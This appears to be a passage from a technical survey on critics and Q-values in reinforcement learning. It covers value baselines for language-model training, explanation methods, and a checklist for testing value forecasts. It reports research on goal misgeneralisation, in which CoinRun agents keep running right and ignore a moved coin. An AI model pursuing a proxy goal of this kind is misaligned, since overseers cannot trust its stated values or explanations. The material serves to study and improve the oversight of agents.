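Estimating values takes more than skill at mathematics, because a value depends on what one particular model will do next. GPT-5, which had no training on that model's outcomes, had a mean squared error of 0.129 when prompted with the problem, the partial answer, and the model's size and average success rate. The trained reasoning critic, which has only 8 billion parameters, reached 0.051. The 0-to-10 scale can't distinguish a 1% chance of success from a 4% chance, which is a limitation when successes are rare.

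Reasoning critics roughly double the compute PPO requires. In Shan and colleagues' main experiment, the model trained with a reasoning critic averaged 51.9% on six mathematics tests, compared with 50.4% for a pretrained standard critic and 50.2% for no critic.

### Training without a value network

Many developers now train without a critic. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several answers to each problem and uses their average reward as the baseline. If two of eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25, so every token in a correct answer gets an advantage of +0.75 and every token in a wrong one gets −0.25. GRPO then divides these values by the standard deviation of the rewards. A variant called RLOO leaves each answer out of its own baseline, which removes a small bias.

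A baseline that averages the rewards of a group of answers to the same prompt estimates only the value at the start of an answer. With eight answers per group and a 50% success rate, the standard error of this estimate is 0.18. If the model succeeds 2% of the time, 85% of these groups contain no success, so every advantage in them is zero.

Since an ordinary critic mostly learns the average for each problem, removing it should barely hurt performance. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, GRPO scored about one percentage point higher than PPO on mathematics for both main models. VAPO scored 2.6 points below PPO on the smaller model and about the same on the larger. VAPO's large advantage on a 32-billion-parameter model may therefore depend on the model or the training setup.

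Other methods estimate values within an answer without training a separate full-size critic. Chen and colleagues pool the outcomes of answers that pass through similar points. Their simpler method, Numca, treats two prefixes as equivalent if they contain the same numbers. Numca reached an error of 0.136 in their test, but on science questions, where numbers matter less, it did no better than the group average. Their more general method, Hista, uses the language model's internal features to measure similarity.

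*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) trains a small predictor on the language model's internal signals. The method samples two answers per problem and predicts each answer's baseline from the other answer's signals, so the baseline can't depend on the tokens it is used to judge.

### What carries over to games and robots

Flat values also occur outside language models. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* found them in FrozenLake, a grid game with random movements and a single reward for reaching the goal. With the training settings fixed, the critic's values became smoother and less accurate as the grid grew. Any agent whose critic learns from one outcome per episode could have the same problem, even if the critic fits returns well.

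These measurements are much harder to repeat outside language models. Wang and colleagues sampled about 5.9 million completions to evaluate their critics. A robot that needed one minute per attempt would take 11 years to make that many, even if someone could restore the scene exactly each time. Games with save states are closer to language models because their states can be restored exactly.

Reading an action's advantage from the change in state value also requires deterministic transitions. Suppose an action leads to certain success or certain failure with equal probability, and every alternative is also worth 0.5. The value moves from 0.5 to 1 or 0, but the action's advantage is zero, so the change in value comes entirely from chance. Language models that search the web or run programs have this problem too, because the tool's reply adds text the model did not choose.

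Bootstrapping usually improved the robot forecasts in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, but that result may not apply to language models either. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, a critic trained on final outcomes had a slightly lower error on new problems than one trained with λ = 0.95 (0.161 against 0.169).

PPO's critic doesn't have the maximisation bias that DQN has, but it gives no values for tokens the model didn't write. Comparing alternative tokens requires adding each one to the prefix and running the critic again, whereas a Q-network outputs the values of all 18 Atari actions at once.

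## Using Q-values to explain what an agent is doing

People who build agents often use Q-values to explain behaviour to others. They might say that an agent turned left because left had the higher Q-value. This is a claim about the agent, and for a DQN agent acting greedily it is true by construction, however wrong the Q-values are. They might also say that turning left gives a better chance of success. This is a claim about the world, and errors in the Q-values can make it false.

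### Plots of value over an episode

In 2013, Mnih and colleagues plotted DQN's predicted value over 30 frames of Seaquest, a submarine game. The value jumped when an enemy appeared, peaked as the agent's torpedo was about to hit it, and fell back to roughly its original level once the enemy was gone. Their 2015 paper, *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, has a similar plot for Breakout, where a ball clears rows of bricks. The value was about 17 while the agent cleared the lowest bricks, 21 when it was about to break through to the top, and above 23 once it had.

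Both readings rely on changes in the value, so they would still hold if every value were too high by the same amount. The value itself is harder to interpret because it isn't measured in game points. Training clips the reward for each brick to 1, so with γ = 0.99 a value of 17 corresponds to a steady rate of about one brick every six steps.

A value can also fall because the agent is doing well. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026) trained a PPO agent on Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent gets a reward of 1 the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, plus or minus 0.1 for changes in health. In the plotted episode, the value started high, dropped quickly as the agent collected achievements, and stayed near zero for most of the rest of the episode. The agent had already earned most of the available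 reward, but someone who read the curve as a forecast of the final score would think it was failing.

Brief peaks are especially suspect. In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Jacob Hilton and colleagues studied a PPO agent in CoinRun, a platform game whose only reward is for reaching a coin, so the value is a discounted probability of success. It once rose from 95% to 98% for a single step because the network responded to a yellow-brown background shape as if it were a coin. Another time it fell from 94% to 85% because the network responded to the crouching agent as if it were a buzzsaw. Neither error lasted long enough to affect the agent's behaviour, but someone who saw only the value curve could easily invent an explanation for both changes.

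### Selecting critical moments

Nobody can watch everything an agent does, so some methods use Q-values to pick out the moments when the choice of action matters most. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, call a state critical if

max Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) > t

where the maximum and average run over the actions and t is a threshold. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, select short clips for a video summary. *From Actions to Words* (2025) gives their measure of a state's importance as max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a). The algorithm keeps the states with the largest values, along with the steps around them.

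User studies support both methods. Amir and Amir found that people judged agents' abilities better from these summaries than from baseline summaries. Huang and colleagues showed 60 people two simulated driving policies, one trained for 10,000 iterations and the other for 3,000. Participants who saw ten critical states from each policy were significantly more willing to take control from the less-trained one. Those who watched a minute of driving, or saw a set of random states, did not make this distinction. Trust ratings differed in the same direction, but not statistically significantly.

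These benefits don't require accurate Q-values. At least two of the less-trained policy's critical states were ones a person would not consider critical, and a supervisor would want to know about such mistakes. The summary becomes misleading when its moments are selected because of noise in the Q-values. If 18 actions are equally good and their errors are spread evenly within ±0.05, the highest and lowest Q-values differ by 0.09 on average. Searching thousands of states for the largest gaps also favours states with large errors, just as taking a maximum favours overestimated actions.

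The two formulas can give very different results. If 17 of 18 actions are worth 0.8 and the last is fatal, the HIGHLIGHTS measure is 0.8, but the measure of Huang and colleagues is only 0.04. If one action is worth 0.8 and the other 17 are fatal, the HIGHLIGHTS measure is still 0.8 and the other is 0.76. Both measures also depend on Q-values for actions that the agent seldom takes, and ordinary episodes don't test those values.

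When rewards are sparse, discounting makes selection by the gap between Q-values favour states near the end of an episode. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1, a choice between certain success and certain failure 200 steps before the reward has a gap of only 0.134. A choice just before the reward that changes the chance of success by 20 percentage points has a gap of 0.20, so it ranks higher even though it affects the outcome less.

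Summaries can also hide differences between agents. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the states with the largest gaps as representative of an agent's best performance. According to *I Don't Think So* (2021), two agents that act alike in those states can have similar summaries even if their overall abilities differ greatly.

### When an apparent preference is noise

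A robot can choose between action A, with a true value of 0.10, and action B, with a true value of 0.12. Each Q-value is independently either 0.05 too high or 0.05 too low, with equal probability. The four possible cases are equally likely:

| Error in A | Error in B | Q-value of A | Q-value of B | Apparent preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.07 | B by 0.02 |
| +0.05 | +0.05 | 0.15 | 0.17 | B by 0.02 |
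| −0.05 | +0.05 | 0.05 | 0.17 | B by 0.12 |
| +0.05 | −0.05 | 0.15 | 0.07 | A by 0.08 |

In the last case, A's Q-value is more than twice B's. A greedy robot chooses A because A has the higher Q-value, but A doesn't work better. In the third case, the Q-values rank the actions correctly, but the gap between them is six times too large. The average apparent gap is 0.06, three times the real one. If the errors were instead spread evenly within ±0.05, the order would be wrong 32% of the time.

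With a single reward of 1 and no discounting, separating action values of 0.10 and 0.12 by two standard errors takes about 1,960 rollouts of each action. Training several networks is a first check that takes less work. If the networks rank the actions differently, the preference is not established. Agreement is weaker evidence, because networks trained the same way can share an error.

### Probabilities of success and split rewards

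*Explainable robotic systems* (2020) points out that people who don't know reinforcement learning may find Q-values hard to understand. Francisco Cruz and colleagues instead explain a simulated robot's actions by their estimated probability of success, and compare three ways to estimate it. The first method uses a memory of past episodes. A later paper, *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios* (2022), gives this estimate as the number of transitions in successful sequences divided by the total number of transitions. The second method learns a separate table of success probabilities alongside the Q-values. The third applies a numerical formula to the Q-values themselves.

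All three methods need to estimate the probability of success accurately, because a person will read "15%" literally, and an error of 0.05 is enough to turn 10% into 15%. A formula that converts a discounted Q-value into a probability also can't distinguish a low chance of success from a long delay before it. A separate table of success probabilities avoids this problem if its updates are undiscounted. Counting past successes avoids bootstrapping, but counts from all of training include the agent's early, weaker policies. If 900 episodes fail and the next 100 succeed 80% of the time, counting all 1,000 gives 8%, although the current policy's success rate is 80%.

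*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and Inam, 2025) replaces the single Q-value with the expected outcome at each future step. The method learns these outcomes with fixed-horizon values like those of De Asis and colleagues, so a user can see whether success is likely and at which step.

Another approach, from Zoe Juozapaitis and colleagues in 2019, splits the value by type of reward. As *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains, the designer writes the reward as a sum of meaningful parts, and the Q-value splits in the same way:

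Q(s, a) = Σ Qₖ(s, a)

where k runs over the types of reward. For example, a delivery robot might get 1 for a delivery and −1 for a collision:

| | Delivery | Collision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 0.60 | −0.10 | 0.50 |
| Route B | 0.55 | −0.02 | 0.53 |

The robot takes route B because the lower risk of collision outweighs the lower chance of delivery. If the delivery values were both 0.10 too high and the collision values both 0.10 too low, the totals and the comparison would stay correct, but the display would show a 20% risk of collision for route A instead of 10%. Each part needs its own calibration test because the total can be calibrated when the parts aren't. All the parts must also describe the same policy, or they won't add up to its Q-value.

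In the user study *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), 46 participants mentioned that the agent tried to maximise its score, and 36 of them had seen such reward bars. One participant noticed a large negative value for future damage to allies, although the learned policy seemed to avoid attacking friendly units. The bars alone can't show whether such a value is an error. In a task with a single reward for success, there is nothing to split, so the method returns the original Q-value.

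The table shows how each use responds to two simple errors.

| Use | Every value 0.2 too high | Every value doubled | What must be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value plot | Same shape | Changes look twice as large | Changes between states |
| Naming the better action | No effect | No effect | Order of actions |
| Picking the largest action gaps | No effect | No effect | Order of gaps across states |
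| Picking gaps above a threshold | No effect | Too many moments | Size of gaps |
| Comparing two actions by reward type | No effect | Trade-off kept, sizes wrong | Size of each difference |
| Stating a chance of success | Wrong | Wrong | Level |

Naming the better action is the only one of these uses that needs just the ranking of Q-values within a state. Real errors also vary across states and actions, so a use can be unreliable even if adding the same amount to every Q-value wouldn't affect it.

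### Why a value is not a reason

A critic can use any cue that predicts return in its training data, even if the cue plays no part in causing the reward. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that values learned from such associations can favour actions that accompany good outcomes without causing them.

Hilton and colleagues give a small example from CoinRun, where coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. If the value should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view, one network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, while another could add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Their forecasts would be identical, so no calibration test on those levels could distinguish them. But a method that divides the value among visible objects would give different explanations for the two networks.

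In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues separated the two cues. They trained PPO agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. When they moved the coin to random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal.

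Langosco and colleagues also compared the critic's average output on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The value was much higher at the end of a level, and the coin made no discernible difference. Such a critic could be perfectly calibrated on the training levels, because the coin was always at the end. Once the coin moves, the same output can be wrong by almost the whole reward. The study did not measure calibration, but these conclusions follow from what the output depends on. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour.

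Limited training data can have a similar effect. When Hilton and colleagues trained agents on only 100 levels, the value rose smoothly through each level, which suggests that the network had memorised the number of steps left. Its features responded to irrelevant background objects. The two agents trained this way completed over 99.9% of their training levels but only 62% and 64% of new ones.

### When the actor and the critic disagree

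In an actor-critic agent, the critic's values may not describe the actor's goal. Langosco and colleagues showed this by making the wall at the end of the level permeable. The critic gave its highest values just before the wall, so an actor with the same goal would have stopped there. But all 114 times the actor reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. The critic had learned to value reaching the wall, while the actor had learned to move right.

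After training, PPO chooses actions without using its critic, so the critic's output can be a useful forecast without being the reason for an action. DQN chooses actions directly from its Q-values, so its forecasts are also the reason for its actions.

### Testing an explanation by changing something

Watching an agent rarely shows which cue matters, because the cues occur together. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) examined this problem for saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. It found 46 claims about agents' behaviour in 11 papers that relied on such maps. Only three of the claims had further experimental support.

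Atrey and colleagues then tested some claims by altering the game. A popular one is that Breakout agents learn to aim at tunnels through the bricks, and some saliency maps do highlight the tunnel. When they moved the brick pattern sideways, the highlighting did not reliably follow the tunnel. In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was highly salient. Changing it in four different ways lowered the agent's performance by different amounts, but the saliency patterns stayed much the same. They conclude that saliency maps can suggest hypotheses but can't confirm them.

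Naderi and colleagues applied the same idea to a critic's values in Crafter. Collecting a diamond requires an iron pickaxe, so they took 3,483 states just before the agent collected its first diamond and created versions with and without each item. In 95.6% of these states, the value was highest when both items were present. They conclude that the critic had learned the rule. However, a critic that added separate bonuses for the diamond and the pickaxe would also pass this test. A stricter test would check whether the diamond adds more value when the agent has the pickaxe.

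They made such a comparison for water. Visible water should add more value when the agent is low on both health and water than when either is full, and this held in 82% of 9,473 states. Editing in a late-game inventory lowered the value of both early and late scenes in 89% of episodes, so the critic uses the inventory as a shortcut to estimate how much reward is left.

Edits like these test whether the value moves in the right direction, but not whether it moves by the right amount. Replacing an unripe plant with a ripe one raised the value by 0.65 on average. Checking that amount would require rollouts from both versions, because eating the ripe plant earns a reward of 1, but the unripe plant might also ripen later.

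The same agent ended 69% of its episodes by walking into lava, and 72% of the states just before these deaths had negative values. Naderi and colleagues suggest that the agent walked into lava to avoid losing reward through falling health, because death by lava carried no penalty. After they retrained an agent with a penalty of 2 for dying, the behaviour disappeared. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because the penalty would also teach an agent to avoid lava if the earlier deaths had been accidents.

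Researchers can also change the network rather than the input. Hilton and colleagues edited their CoinRun agent's weights to remove a feature that seemed to detect buzzsaws. The share of levels it failed by hitting a buzzsaw rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while other failures hardly changed. This is good evidence that the agent used the feature. The agent also had other ways of detecting buzzsaws, because making them invisible raised the failure rate to 32.2%.

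Recent studies look for value estimates inside language models, usually with a probe. For example, *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* uses a small predictor that estimates how hard a problem is for the model but does not check the answer in progress. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) makes the same distinction.

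In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) switched off the neurons their probe relied on most. Setting 1% of the neurons in a single layer to zero reduced accuracy on a mathematics test from 75% to 20%, averaged over four layers. Accuracy barely changed when they switched off random neurons instead, or when they switched off the chosen neurons on two tests of factual recall.

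These neurons matter for reasoning, but that is not yet evidence that the model uses them to predict success. The researchers acknowledge that the neurons may matter simply because their activations are unusually large, and that probes trained on different answers might select different neurons. A more direct test would raise or lower the supposed value signal and see whether the model acts as if success had become more or less likely, for example by checking its work more often.

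### Tests before showing a Q-value as a forecast

1. Define the forecast. The earlier eight-question checklist identifies what the Q-value predicts. If users need the chance of success within a time limit, show an estimate of that instead of a discounted return.

2. Run fresh episodes of the policy that people will use, and draw a reliability diagram. If a supervisor will leave a robot alone above 0.8, the predictions above 0.8 need the most testing.

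3. If the display compares actions, use forced-action rollouts to measure the difference. When it is too small to distinguish from error, show the actions as tied.

4. Repeat the calibration test under changed conditions, especially with cues separated that always occurred together in training. A small test can reveal a large failure. If a critic predicts almost certain success on new levels but the agent completes only 62% of them, 40 levels are enough to expose the gap of nearly 38 points, because the standard error is about 8 points.

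5. Change the feature named in the explanation. If a robot supposedly slows down because of a pedestrian, remove the pedestrian and check the value, the robot's action and the measured return. A change in the value alone doesn't explain the action.

6. For an actor-critic agent, check how often the actor's choice matches the critic's ranking. Where they disagree, the critic's output may still be a valid forecast, but it should not be presented as the agent's reason.

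7. Repeat the tests when the policy changes or people start acting on the forecasts. If a supervisor takes over whenever the forecast is below 0.3, nobody sees how often the robot would have succeeded alone. Where it is safe, letting the robot continue in a random share of those cases keeps the low forecasts testable.
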